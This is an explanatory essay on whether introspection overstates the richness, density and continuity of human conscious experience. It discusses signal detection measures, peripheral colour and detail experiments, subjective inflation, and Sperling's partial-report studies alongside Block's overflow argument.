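# Whether introspection overestimates the richness, density and order of conscious experience

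## The claim and what would test it

Introspection is forming a judgement about one's current or just-past experience by attending to it. People who do this tend to describe their experience as continuous, full of many things at once, and detailed across the whole visual field. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about whether that description is accurate since at least William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890). Many researchers now think it is exaggerated. Others reply that the experiments used to support this view measure memory, attention or caution in answering rather than the experience itself.

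A commuter drives a familiar road while going over an unpleasant exchange with her boss. She stops at the red light and keeps to her lane, but when she reaches the car park she remembers almost nothing of the journey. Did she have any visual experience of the road, or did her eyes guide the car without it? Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, raises a case like this because both ordinary people and researchers disagree about the answer. Mind wandering at the wheel is common enough. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, volunteers drove the same simulated highway twice a day for five days and reported mind wandering at 70.1% of the tones that prompted them to say where their attention was, though the experimenters had deliberately made the drive monotonous.

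The commuter's blank memory doesn't show that she experienced nothing, because she may have forgotten the drive afterwards. In *Forgotten or never consciously processed?*, Richards and Charlton (2020) had 38 people drive a 20-minute simulated route on familiar local roads. They asked the drivers whether they had stopped at each of four locations and whether there had been a vehicle ahead, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Drivers questioned within a second, after 20 seconds or after 45 seconds got between 68% and 70% of the answers right, while those questioned only at the end got 50.6%. Accuracy about the vehicle ahead fell from 92% within a second to 59% at the end, but memory for having stopped did not decline. People in all four groups thought their memory was very poor, and many said they had been "driving on autopilot".

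So the commuter may have taken in a good deal that she lost within minutes. That is weaker than showing that she experienced it. A correct answer about the car ahead shows that the information had reached her, and whether information of that kind brings experience with it is exactly what the two sides dispute. (The drivers also knew that questions were coming, and the pauses may have made the groups who answered along the way more alert.)

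The question is whether the commuter's processing of the road had phenomenal character, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can define phenomenal character by breaking it into parts, or by its function in the mind, since researchers still disagree about what that function is. He instead gives examples of what clearly has it, such as silent speech, dreams, deliberate mental images and thrills of emotion, and of what clearly lacks it, such as immune responses and the earliest stages of visual processing. He also advises against the word "aware", because the commuter was clearly aware of the red light in the sense that she stopped for it, whether or not she consciously experienced it.

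Philosophers also disagree about what introspection involves. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales takes it to be focusing attention on one's current experience in order to judge it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many philosophers doubt that attention or direct detection of mental states is always part of it. The entry's less contentious minimal condition is that introspection aims at judgements about one's own mind and not, at least not directly, about things outside it. People easily break this condition. A driver who reasons "there were trees on the left, so I must have had an experience of green" has reported on the trees. Psychologists call this the stimulus error, in which people report the object, or what they probably saw, instead of their experience.

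### Three claims in one

The everyday description of experience runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

- **Richness** is how much detail an experience holds. The far edge of a visual scene might come with sharp contours and definite colours, or with little more than a sense that something is there.
- **Density** is how many things are in experience at once, across all the senses, and for how much of the time.
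- **Order** is continuity and organisation: whether experience runs on without gaps, and whether its parts come arranged or in a jumble.

How detailed experience is and how continuous it is can vary independently. If the commuter had a dim, colourless impression of the road for the whole journey, her visual experience was continuous but lacked detail. If she had a crisp view of each traffic light and nothing in between, it was detailed but full of gaps. An experiment showing that people overrate the sharpness of their peripheral vision is therefore not direct evidence about whether they feel their shoes all day.

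The rich view holds that experience at any moment contains much more than what a person attends to, often in several senses at once. The thin view holds that it is limited to one or a few attended things. These names are a little misleading, because both views concern how much a person experiences at once more than how detailed it is.

James held the rich view, writing that "our whole cubic capacity is sensibly alive". The philosopher John Searle agreed, arguing that people can turn their attention to a background hum at will, so they must have been experiencing it already. Schwitzgebel objects that this shows only that the brain processes the hum before attention reaches it. On the thin side, the psychologist Julian Jaynes thought that someone absorbed in a book is rarely conscious even of where they are sitting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people mistake detail they could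 get by moving their eyes for detail they already have. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock concluded from their experiments that people do not experience what they do not attend to.

Two other positions are more about people's reports than about the experience itself. Schwitzgebel thinks people's reports about their experience are too unreliable to decide between the rich and thin views, though he tentatively favours the rich one. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who has people carry a beeper and then interviews them about their experience when it goes off, thinks people are often wrong about their inner lives until they have been trained to describe them.

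Fewer people may hold the rich view than the debate tends to assume. Of the 21 volunteers in Schwitzgebel's own beeper study, eleven leaned towards the rich view at the outset and ten towards the thin one, but they were mostly philosophy students and other academics, so they are not a representative sample. Researchers may also be wrong about how detailed people take their experience to be. *Deflating inflation* (Abid, 2019) criticises researchers who set out to explain the apparent richness of vision for assuming that it seems to people precise, pixelated and instantaneous, like a snapshot. If people never thought of their experience in that way, finding that it is unlike a snapshot does not show that they were mistaken.

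### Experience, belief and performance

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing between a person's experience, their beliefs or reports about it, and their performance on a test. The claim that introspection overestimates the richness, density and order of experience is about the relation between experience and belief.

| | The person reports rich experience | The person reports thin experience |
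|---|---|---|
| **The experience is rich** | Accuracy | Underreporting |
| **The experience is thin** | Overestimation | Accuracy |

The table does not include test performance, and a test score alone cannot place anyone in it. Suppose someone is sure of seeing a whole room clearly, then cannot name a playing card that a friend holds up a little to one side. They have learned something surprising about their eyesight. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007) distinguishes this kind of mistake about one's abilities from a misjudgment about one's experience. Background knowledge might make the periphery look sharp without helping the person read the card. Schwitzgebel doubts that it does, but ruling it out takes a further argument.

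Scores and reports can also diverge in the opposite direction, when people say that they saw nothing and then guess what was there at well above chance. One explanation is that they perceived it without experiencing it, but Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, prefer another. A person may see an object's colour but miss its shape. If the only permitted answers are "seen" and "not seen", a cautious person says "not seen", then uses the colour to guess well. Kim and Chong argue that many supposed gaps between experience and performance are mismatches between the measures, that such gaps shrink when experimenters offer graded answers, and that people judge their own experience better than the literature assumes. They acknowledge that their argument concerns only experience that a person can put to some use, and cannot test claims about experience that makes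 no difference to anything a person does.

*An embarrassment of richnesses* goes further in defending rich experience. It argues that people's introspective judgements are well justified and so count as evidence in their own right, and that failures to notice changes and unexpected objects are consistent with experience being as full as it seems. These failures are also consistent with the thin view. Someone who doesn't mention an object may not have experienced it, may have experienced it and forgotten, or may have had a vague impression that didn't seem worth reporting. An experiment supports one side only to the extent that it makes the other explanations hard to believe.

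One objection to the whole table is that nobody can be wrong about how things appear to them, so their beliefs about their experience must match it. Schwitzgebel answers that "appears" can express an opinion without describing an experience, as in "It appears to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat", or it can describe an experience, as when someone who knows that two lines are equal says "The top line appears longer". Sincerity may guarantee that people hold the opinion they express, but it doesn't guarantee that they describe their experience correctly. People who look at a weak illusion do hesitate, and change their minds, about whether one line looks longer to them.

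### The refrigerator light

Introspection can lead to the refrigerator-light error, which is concluding that something is always in experience because it is there whenever one checks. A child might similarly conclude that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time the door opens. If someone asks whether you feel your feet in your shoes, you will probably feel them. But the question may have produced the feeling, so your answer doesn't show that you felt them a minute ago. Jaynes compared the error to asking a flashlight in a dark room to look for something with no light on it. Since there is light wherever the flashlight points, it "would have to conclude that there is light everywhere".

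The error can affect judgements about detail as well as density. Someone who wonders whether the stapler on the desk looks clear will look at it and find it clear, and the same goes for the pen. Morales adds that attending to an experience can change its strength, making a pain more intense or a mental image more vivid, so even a careful check may not find the experience as it was before.

This argument removes a reason for the rich view but doesn't show that the view is false, since a light that is always on will also be on at every check. The obvious remedy is to ask people, by surprise, about the moment just before the question, as Schwitzgebel did with his beepers. But their reports then depend on memory, even if only for a second or so, and anything they forget in that time will look as if it was never there.

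### Sensitivity and criterion

Caution in answering is one rival explanation that psychologists can measure. They use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how ready the person is to say yes. Morales illustrates the difference with a man standing in an unlit alley. A passer-by takes him for a shadow and judges the alley empty. If she had heard that a robber was loose nearby, she would have judged from the same dim shape that someone was there. The visual evidence is the same in both cases, but she needs less of it to say yes in the second.

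In a typical experiment a faint target is present on some trials and absent on others, and on each trial the observer says "yes" or "no". Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of target-present trials on which the observer says yes. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of target-absent trials on which the observer says yes. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

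d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is 0 for an observer who cannot tell presence from absence, and it grows as the observer gets better. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes. A value of 0 favours neither answer, a positive value is conservative (cautious), and a negative value is liberal. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning, so the sign convention needs checking before papers are compared.

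The neutral observer below comes from a worked case in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and the liberal one from Stanislaw and Todorov.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | about 2 | 0 |
| Liberal observer | 93% | 31% | 1.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 |

The neutral and liberal observers separate presence from absence equally well, but neither hits alone nor the percentage of correct answers shows this. Judged by hits alone, the liberal observer seems to see more. Judged by the percentage of correct answers, with equal numbers of the two kinds of trial, the neutral observer seems to see more, scoring 84% against 81%. If the criterion moves by the same amount to the cautious side, to c = +0.50, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%. This observer denies seeing nearly a third of the targets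 but is as sensitive as the other two. A bare "I didn't see it" is therefore weak evidence of thin experience unless the experimenter also knows how often the same person says "I saw it" when nothing was there.

The method assumes that the evidence on target-present and target-absent trials follows two normal distributions with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ shifts with the criterion. A plain yes/no experiment cannot check whether the spreads are equal, and Stanislaw and Todorov doubt that they are equal in every task. To check, experimenters need to collect graded ratings.

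It is harder to tell what a liberal criterion means for experience. Some researchers propose subjective inflation, the hypothesis that people judge weak, unattended or peripheral signals as if they carried more detail than they do. If this happens in a judgement after perception, the person belongs in the overestimation cell of the table. But Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020), in *Defending subjective inflation*, hold that it happens within perception. On their account the added detail may be part of the experience, so someone who reports a vivid periphery could be describing the experience correctly while being wrong about how good the underlying signal is. Both accounts predict the same hits and false alarms.

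Morales wants to apply the whole scheme to introspection, with the strength of an experience replacing the strength of a stimulus. On this model, people judge strong pains and vivid images more accurately than faint ones, and of two people with the same faint pain, a liberal introspector reports it and a conservative one does not. The model explains why introspection might be good in some conditions and bad in others, which is an improvement on calling it infallible or hopeless. But it is harder to test than the perceptual version. An experimenter who shows a faint target knows on which trials it was there and can count hits and false alarms against that record, whereas nobody has such a record of another person's experience.

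## Detail and colour at the edge of vision

The eye picks up much less away from the point of gaze than most people expect.

People see shape and colour precisely only in the one or two degrees around the point of gaze, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Light from this region falls on the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina where the colour-sensitive cells, the cones, are packed most closely. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, give two reasons for the loss of precision away from the centre. The density of cones falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees, and a disproportionate share of the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, handles the centre of the visual field.

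Objects in the periphery also interfere with one another. A person who can read a single letter off to one side often cannot read it once other letters surround it, which psychologists call crowding. Crowding is probably the normal state of peripheral vision, since most things in an everyday scene have neighbours. Objects also tend to look smaller in the periphery, and fine stripes look finer.

### How wide is the clear region?

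Dennett suggested a demonstration that people can try at home. A person draws a playing card without looking at it, fixes their eyes on a point straight ahead, and holds the card at arm's length just outside their field of view. They then move it slowly towards the centre, keeping their eyes still, and notice when they can tell its colour, suit and value. Schwitzgebel reports that most people are astonished that they still can't tell a jack from a queen when the card is almost straight in front of them.

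The card tests eyesight, not experience, so Schwitzgebel also asks them how wide a region looks clear to them at any one moment. Most say it is fairly wide, something like a square foot of desk with sharply defined shapes, colours and textures. At arm's length, a foot is about 30 degrees across.

Eric Schwitzgebel suspects that people who think most of their visual field is clear fall into the refrigerator-light error, because they look at each object as they check whether it is clear. To avoid this, they can stare at one point and think about the rest of the field or, better, let their eyes roam over a book cover while they attend to the parts they are not looking at. Most of those who try this conclude that they were wrong before, that clarity drops within a few degrees of the centre, and that the clear region is tiny and jumps around against an indistinct background.

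Schwitzgebel gathered this evidence in informal conversations, without counting the answers, and he already had a view, though he hopes he didn't browbeat anyone. His argument holds whether people's first or second answer was right, as long as their experience stayed the same in between. If the first was right, then careful reflection misled them the second time, so introspection still failed. He allows that holding the eyes still could shrink the region that looks clear, so the version with moving eyes is stronger evidence.

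### Removing the colour

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested people who didn't know that their peripheral vision was being studied. Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes and watched 360-degree films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal. Their only task was to look around as they would in real life. Seven seconds into the fifth film, the colour outside a circle around the point of gaze began to fade. Five seconds later everything outside the circle was grey, and it stayed grey for the last eight seconds while the coloured circle moved with the person's eyes.

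The experimenters then asked four increasingly pointed questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether the colours had been different. They counted people as having missed the change only if they answered no to all four and, after being shown the effect, confirmed that they hadn't noticed it before. Each of the 160 volunteers saw one size of circle, with 40 people per size.

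| Radius of the coloured circle | People who did not notice the grey surroundings |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

When colour was limited to a circle with a radius of 10 degrees, less than 5% of the visual field, 12 of 40 people did not notice and the other 28 did. More people failed to notice when the circle was larger, but the larger circles left colour across much of the display, which was only about 90 degrees wide. The circles also had no sharp edge to reveal the change, because the colours were at full strength only within four degrees of the point of gaze and faded steadily from there to the edge of the circle.

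Attention made a large difference. In a second experiment, 20 people who had taken part in the first watched for the fading and pressed a button when they saw it. They now detected it half the time when the coloured circle had a radius of about 37.5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a circle of that size still fills less than a third of what people see in everyday life.

People can see colour at the edge of vision. The outer retina has roughly 4,000 cones per square millimetre. People are worse at seeing the colour of small targets there, but they see it nearly as well as at the centre when experimenters enlarge the targets to make up for the smaller share of cortex devoted to the periphery. Every volunteer in the headset study also saw the grey surroundings clearly once an experimenter pointed them out.

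Cohen and Rubenstein found a similar effect with photographs, according to Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?*. They showed people pictures that kept their true colours only in a small central patch. The rest was either grey or in the wrong hues, with red swimming pools and blue trees. The distortion was missed by 75% of people when they had to look for faces at the centre, and by 40% when they had to say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The wrong hues were as hard to spot as the grey.

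The 12 people's answers to the four questions fit at least three explanations of what they experienced while their surroundings in the headset were grey. They may never have had any definite experience of colour at the edge of vision, so the fade took nothing away, and people who describe a colourful periphery are overestimating. They may have seen colour and then grey without noticing the difference, in which case the usual description was right until the fade began. Or their brains may have gone on supplying colour, so that they described their experience correctly even though they were wrong about the film.

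Participants may also have noticed the grey and then forgotten it. Cohen and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone could see colour disappear from over 95% of the visual world and immediately forget it, but they accept that questioning people afterwards may not be able to rule this out.

In a small follow-up experiment, reported in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory supplies the missing colour. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Later, before turning their heads towards part of a scene, half of them saw the neighbouring part and the other half saw a plain grey image. On the last trial, only a central circle had any colour. Two of the six people who had seen the neighbouring part noticed, and none of the other six did. The researchers infer that memory of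 a place supports the impression of a colourful world, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The result also isn't clearly what the idea predicts, since people whose memory was filling in the missing colour should have found its absence harder to notice.

### Detail from the next eye movement

If people do have the impression that their visual field is detailed all the way across, it might come from their eye movements. People move their eyes three or four times a second, and whatever they look at becomes sharp, so perhaps they build up a complete picture from one sharp view after another.

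Beatson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, people look directly at very little of a scene. When someone makes a peanut butter sandwich, nearly every fixation lands on things like the jar, knife, bread and hands. Second, people carry very little over from one fixation to the next, perhaps three or four objects in compressed form. In one experiment, participants saw 12 dots, moved their eyes, and saw 12 more. Together the dots would have filled all but one place in a 25-place grid. If participants had combined the two views, the gap should have been obvious, but they did not see a combined pattern.

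This counts against a stored panorama, but not against the simpler idea that no picture ever builds up and people believe the whole scene is sharp because each part is sharp whenever they check it. Dennett holds this view, while the philosopher Alva Noë thinks the sense of richness consists in having the detail within reach. The simpler idea explains why people believe the whole scene is sharp, but it does less to explain why the periphery doesn't look obviously poor between checks.

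### Summary statistics

The periphery still carries a lot of information in compressed form, which may be why it doesn't look poor. According to the Texture Tiling Model, the visual system pools signals within regions of the periphery that get larger further from the point of gaze. It keeps statistics about each region, such as the mix of colours and orientations and how they go together, but loses their exact arrangement. A tree at the edge of vision would look green and leafy, but no particular leaf would be visible. Researchers have made pairs of images that share these statistics but differ in their local arrangement, and people can't tell them apart. Pooling could also explain crowding, since a letter's features would get mixed up with those of its neighbours.

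If this is right, people can correctly say that there are leaves all over the left side of their view, but they are wrong if they claim to see each leaf. Even summaries seem to need some attention, though. In *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision*, Hawkins, Evans and colleagues (2022) confirmed for central vision an earlier finding that people can judge how varied a group of colours is while attending to something else, with no loss of performance. In parts of the periphery that people were barely attending to, the judgements got worse, and people's confidence showed that they knew this.

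Accuracy declines more gently in other tests. In *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*, accuracy in judging image patches of equal size fell by only 10% in one experiment and 7% in another as the patches moved away from the centre. These small drops are evidence against the view that peripheral vision contains almost nothing.

Knotts and colleagues ask why peripheral vision doesn't feel coarse if it is coarse, which summaries still leave unexplained. Their answer is subjective inflation.

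### How noise produces more yes answers

Signal detection theory offers a mechanism. Suppose a person says "yes" whenever an internal signal passes a fixed cut-off, and uses the same cut-off for every part of the scene. If signals from unattended places vary more from trial to trial, they will pass the cut-off by accident more often, including when nothing is there.

In an invented example of the effect, the cut-off is 1.5 and the signal averages 0 when there is no target. The standard deviation is 1 for attended signals and 2 for unattended ones.

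| | Average signal from the target | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended | 2 | 69% | 7% | 2 | +0.50 |
| Unattended, with a stronger target | 4 | 89% | 23% | 2 | −0.25 |
| Attended, weak target | 1 | 31% | 7% | 1 | +1.00 |
| Unattended, same weak target | 1 | 40% | 23% | 0.5 | +0.50 |

In the top two rows, the experimenter has strengthened the unattended target until sensitivity is equal, and the person says yes more often without attention, whether or not a target is there. The cut-off stays the same, but c changes because it expresses the cut-off relative to the spread of the signals. In the bottom two rows, the target is equally weak in both places, and the person reports it more often where they are less sensitive. This happens only with weak targets. If the target's average signal were 2 in both places, hits would fall from 69% with attention to 60% without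 it, because the extra noise would push more signals below the cut-off.

The psychologist Hakwan Lau and his colleagues tested this in the experiments that *Deflating inflation* singles out as the most direct evidence for inflation in vision. People saw a cue showing which pair of locations on a screen to attend to, then faint striped patches in visual noise. A second cue showed which pair to judge, and on 30% of trials it was the pair they had not been attending to. After the experimenters adjusted the contrast to make sensitivity equal, people reported a target more often at the unattended locations, whether or not one was there. In other experiments they judged which way the stripes tilted and rated how visible the tilt was, and at equal sensitivity they gave the unattended patches higher ratings. When the contrast was the same in both places, the difference appeared for faint patches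 and disappeared or reversed for the clearest ones, much as the model predicts. Feedback after every trial did not remove the bias towards reporting a target.

The group has also compared the centre of vision with the periphery. They raised the contrast of peripheral targets until people were equally sensitive in both areas, but people were still more willing to say they saw something in the periphery, again despite feedback.

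In *Inflation versus filling-in*, Odegaard, Chang and colleagues also studied confidence. People judged the tilt of a striped patch in the periphery, either alone or with a patch on each side. Crowding made them less accurate and made their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. When they were wrong, they were more confident if the patch had been crowded than if it had been alone. In a second experiment, which drew on summary statistics, people often reported items that weren't there. The researchers distinguish filling-in, in which the brain generates the missing content, from inflation, in which the content may stay weak or absent.

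### Does saying yes more often mean seeing more?

These experiments show that people say yes more readily and feel surer. *Deflating inflation* objects that neither finding is about how things look to them. The bias's resistance to feedback doesn't show that it is part of what people see, since a superstitious person keeps knocking on wood whatever the evidence. Confidence can also vary independently of visual experience. Someone with their eyes shut can be sure of what is in front of them, and a student gripped by Descartes's doubts can see perfectly well while being sure of nothing. Visibility ratings are no better as evidence, since Lau's group itself explains them by the same kind of cut-off as yes answers.

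Knotts and colleagues concede that no experiment can currently settle the matter directly, so they argue for what they consider the best explanation. They think it unlikely that anything like superstition affects judgements of faint stripes. *Deflating inflation* had suggested that people are overconfident about crowded patches because they know that in ordinary life they could look directly at them. But people could also look directly at the uncrowded patches, and they weren't overconfident about those. Knotts and colleagues also point out that some real illusions show up as a change in criterion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines appear to differ in length because the tails at their ends point in different directions.

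The comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion is weaker than its proponents suggest. People who know about that illusion still see unequal lines but can learn to give the right answer, whereas people in the inflation experiments kept giving biased answers despite feedback. The mechanism in the table explains this without referring to how anything looks. Someone who can't keep separate cut-offs for attended and unattended places will keep saying yes too often in one of them, however much feedback they get. Resistance to feedback therefore shows little more than that the bias isn't a deliberate strategy. The fixed cut-off is also disputed, and *Deflating inflation* notes that models in which people adjust to their own uncertainty fit the same results equally well.

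Knotts and colleagues also suggest that inflated detail might be experienced like the hidden corner of a square that is partly covered by a disc. The whole square seems to be there, although nobody sees the covered corner. Inflated detail may likewise seem present without the colours and contours of things that people actually see. If so, people who report sharp detail at the edge of vision are still overstating what they experience, and only those who report a sense that the detail is there are right.

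### Are people overconfident at the edge?

The crowding experiment compared one peripheral display with another, so it can't show that people trust their peripheral vision more than their central vision. *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* (Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi, 2021) compared the two directly. In 500 trials each, fifteen people judged the tilt of one striped patch at the point of gaze and another 30 degrees to the side, then said which judgement was more likely to be right. They tended to trust the central judgement more even when they were equally accurate in both places, which is the opposite of what inflation predicts. They were equally confident in the two judgements only when the peripheral one was better by about two units on the z scale, which is the gap between guessing on a two-way choice and getting 98% right.

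The result depends on the task, however. In *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task*, people sorted scenes into deserts, beaches, mountains and forests after seeing only the middle of the picture or only the area around the middle. When accuracy was matched, they were more confident about the surrounding area. Beatson and colleagues conclude that people know fairly well what peripheral vision can do, and trust it for the general character of a scene but not for fine detail. If that is right, inflation can't explain the impression of fine detail it was meant to explain.

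Beatson and colleagues also describe preliminary findings from a 2025 conference. People used a more liberal criterion in the unattended periphery even after the experimenters told them about the bias, but when performance was matched, their confidence fell as the patches moved outwards. Odegaard and colleagues had argued that the earlier results concern experience because people showed both a liberal criterion and overconfidence, but in these findings the liberal criterion occurred without overconfidence.

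### An edge that the brain fills in

Beatson and colleagues prefer to say that the brain constructs part of what people see at the edge of vision. In the uniformity illusion, people stare at the middle of a display whose outer part has a different pattern. After several seconds, many report that the outer part has changed to match the middle, though the display is the same. When experimenters then made the whole display uniform, many people went on seeing the outer part as it had looked during the illusion, which would be odd if they had only stopped attending to it. Several seconds is much longer than an ordinary fixation, but a newer version with no visible boundary between the two parts produced the illusion after one second.

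Knowing an object's usual colour may also add colour to what people see. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey tend to overshoot into blue, as if to cancel a yellow they expect. Across a range of objects with typical colours, this overshoot was larger 10 degrees from the point of gaze than at the centre.

If the brain does this routinely, the edge of vision really looks fuller than the signal from the eye would allow. People who say so are describing their experience correctly, and are wrong only if they conclude that they could read the card.

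### What people know about their own periphery

All of these explanations assume that people take their vision to be uniformly detailed, which Kim and Chong doubt. In research they review, people judging their own vision during a task were aware that its resolution falls with distance from the point of gaze. People who were shown arrays of letters or rectangles and given graded descriptions to choose from reported partial and generic experiences of the items. Some displays also look uneven to anyone. In the honeycomb illusion, a regular lattice has small barbs at every corner, but people see the barbs only near where they are looking, even when they move their eyes around.

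*An embarrassment of richnesses* maintains that even researchers who deny that visual experience is rich agree that it appears rich. "Rich" there means that many colours and shapes appear at many places in the visual field. Experience can appear rich in this sense even to people who are aware that the colours and shapes at the edge are less distinct.

People seem to do well when they judge a particular patch while looking at a display, and much worse when they make general claims. They say that a square foot of desk is sharp all at once, and they are amazed that they missed the loss of colour in the headset. Part of their mistake is about what they are able to notice. The clearest evidence that they overestimate the experience itself is how wide they say the clear region is, and this comes mainly from Schwitzgebel's conversations. The laboratory experiments have better numbers, but they measure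 noticing, yes answers and confidence, not how wide the clear region seems to people.

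## How much is seen in a single glance

A brief glance is the easiest way to study how many things a person experiences at once, because the eyes have little time to move from one thing to the next.

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed arrays of 6 to 12 letters for between 15 and 500 milliseconds and asked observers to report all the letters they had seen. They could report about four. He then repeated the task but played a tone just after the array disappeared. A high tone meant they should report the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. They could now report almost every letter in the row he chose.

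Observers didn't know beforehand which row they would have to report, so their score on one row is a sample of what they had available from the whole array. If there are three rows of four letters and someone can report three letters from whichever row the tone indicates, they must have had about nine letters available when the tone sounded, though they could never have listed nine. An examiner reasons the same way when she asks a student about a few random topics and infers how much of the course the student knows.

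The usual explanation is that people have a brief visual memory, now called iconic memory, which holds much more than working memory. Working memory is limited to the roughly four items that people can keep in mind and use. Iconic memory fades within a few hundred milliseconds, so when observers try to report all the letters, most have faded by the time they name the first few.

Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003) found something similar without asking anyone to name letters. They showed eight rectangles around a central dot for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again, one of which might have turned on its side. A line pointed to the rectangle observers had to judge. When the line appeared only with the second set, observers could keep track of about four of the eight rectangles. When it appeared with the first set, they were nearly always right, since they had only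 one rectangle to watch. When it appeared during the blank, they did almost as well.

To turn such answers into a number of rectangles, suppose that a person remembers K of the N rectangles, notices any change in those, and guesses "changed" with probability g for the others. The hit rate is then H = K/N + (1 − K/N)g. If the false-alarm rate, FA, is a fair estimate of g, solving for K gives the formula that Landman and colleagues used:

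K = N(H − FA) / (1 − FA)

Someone who notices 60% of the changes among eight rectangles, and wrongly reports a change on 20% of the trials without one, remembers 8 × (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 4 rectangles. Without the correction for false alarms, people who readily say "changed" would seem to remember more than they do.

The benefit of a cue during the blank can be fairly modest. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer reran the experiment with 29 people and found that the cue raised the estimated number of rectangles available to report from 3.9 to 5.8 out of eight, and from 4.4 to 6.6 out of twelve. Even with the cue, people had only a little over half of the twelve rectangles available.

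### Block's overflow argument

Information can be available to a person without being part of their experience. The philosopher Ned Block argues that in these experiments it was part of their experience. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness. A person has access to something, in his sense, if they can use it in reasoning, in deciding what to do and in what they say. Applied to Sperling's letters, his argument goes like this:

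1. When the array disappears, observers still have specific information about nearly all the letters, since they can report any row on demand.
2. Working memory has room for only about four letters, so observers have access to about four as specific letters. They have access to the others only as "some more letters".
3. Observers experience all or nearly all of the letters as specific letters.
4. So they experience some specific letters without having access to them. This is overflow.
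5. If experience and access were the same thing, nobody could experience something without having access to it.
6. So experience and access are different things.

Researchers who think that experience is a kind of access have to reject one of the premises. Most accept the first, since the scores are hard to explain otherwise, and reject the third. They think that detailed information about every letter is held in an unconscious store, and that observers experience a row in detail only after the tone directs their attention to it.

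Researchers disagree about what observers experience before the tone. Cohen and Dennett, and separately the philosopher James Stazicker, think observers experience most of the letters only generically. They see that there are letters all over the array without seeing which letters they are, just as someone can see that a distant sign has writing on it. Kouider and colleagues think observers experience fragments, such as a curve here and an upright stroke there. Others think the tone affects the experience itself. It may, for example, help observers resolve an ambiguous impression of the bottom row. In that case, someone could correctly remember seeing the bottom row clearly without having seen it clearly before the tone.

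Block accepts that the scores alone can't rule these explanations out. He argues that researchers should prefer the explanation that fits what observers say about their own experience, unless they have evidence that the observers are wrong. He says observers typically report seeing all the letters. The generic and fragmentary accounts, unlike his, therefore imply that observers are under an illusion about their own experience. Kouider and colleagues accept this implication and say their account predicts the illusion.

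So the third premise depends on what observers say.

### What observers say they saw

Sperling recorded that his observers "enigmatically insist that they have seen more than they can remember afterwards". But he had only five observers, he was interested in memory, and he didn't describe how he asked them about their experience.

Cova and colleagues traced the later claims that observers report seeing all the letters and found that nearly all led back to these remarks. One commonly cited source, a 1988 book by the psychologist Bernard Baars, offers no new evidence. Others are early twentieth-century studies with three participants each, one of whom was always the experimenter. Block wrote in 1995 that he experienced all the letters as specific letters and would like to know whether other people did.

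De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider (2009) tested whether observers could be wrong about which letters were in an array. They mixed false letters, symbols that look like letters, in with the real ones, then showed observers between three and eight items and asked them to pick those they felt had been in the array. According to *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance*, observers strongly expected letters and reported false ones as real.

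One would expect this if observers experienced only a fragment or a vague letter shape and their expectations supplied the rest. But one would also expect it if they had a complete and vivid experience of the wrong letter, in which case their experience was detailed and they reported it correctly. Cova and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't distinguish generic from specific experience. Observers also chose from a list after the array had gone, so some may have been working out which letters had probably been there.

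In Cova and colleagues' first study, 50 people with no training in introspection tried to report as many letters as they could from arrays of 12, with no tone. On average, they got 4.2 letters right and reported 0.3 that weren't there. After each of three blocks of trials, they chose the description that best fitted their experience.

| "I felt like I saw..." | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
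| all the letters in detail, and could identify them | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| all the letters in detail, without necessarily identifying them | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| all the letters, but not in detail | 34% | 36% | 38% |
| most of the letters, but not all | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| only a small part of the letters | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| nothing | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Only 16% to 20% chose either of the descriptions that fit Block's account. In interviews afterwards, the researchers described two hypotheses and asked participants which better matched their experience. Seventy-two per cent chose the generic or partial hypothesis and 22% chose overflow.

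After each block, people also answered the simpler question of whether they felt they had seen all the letters. The proportion who said yes rose from 22% to 50% over the three blocks, though people's choices among the descriptions hardly changed. They had probably begun to take "saw all the letters" to include seeing them vaguely. Sperling's observers may also have meant only that they saw the letters vaguely.

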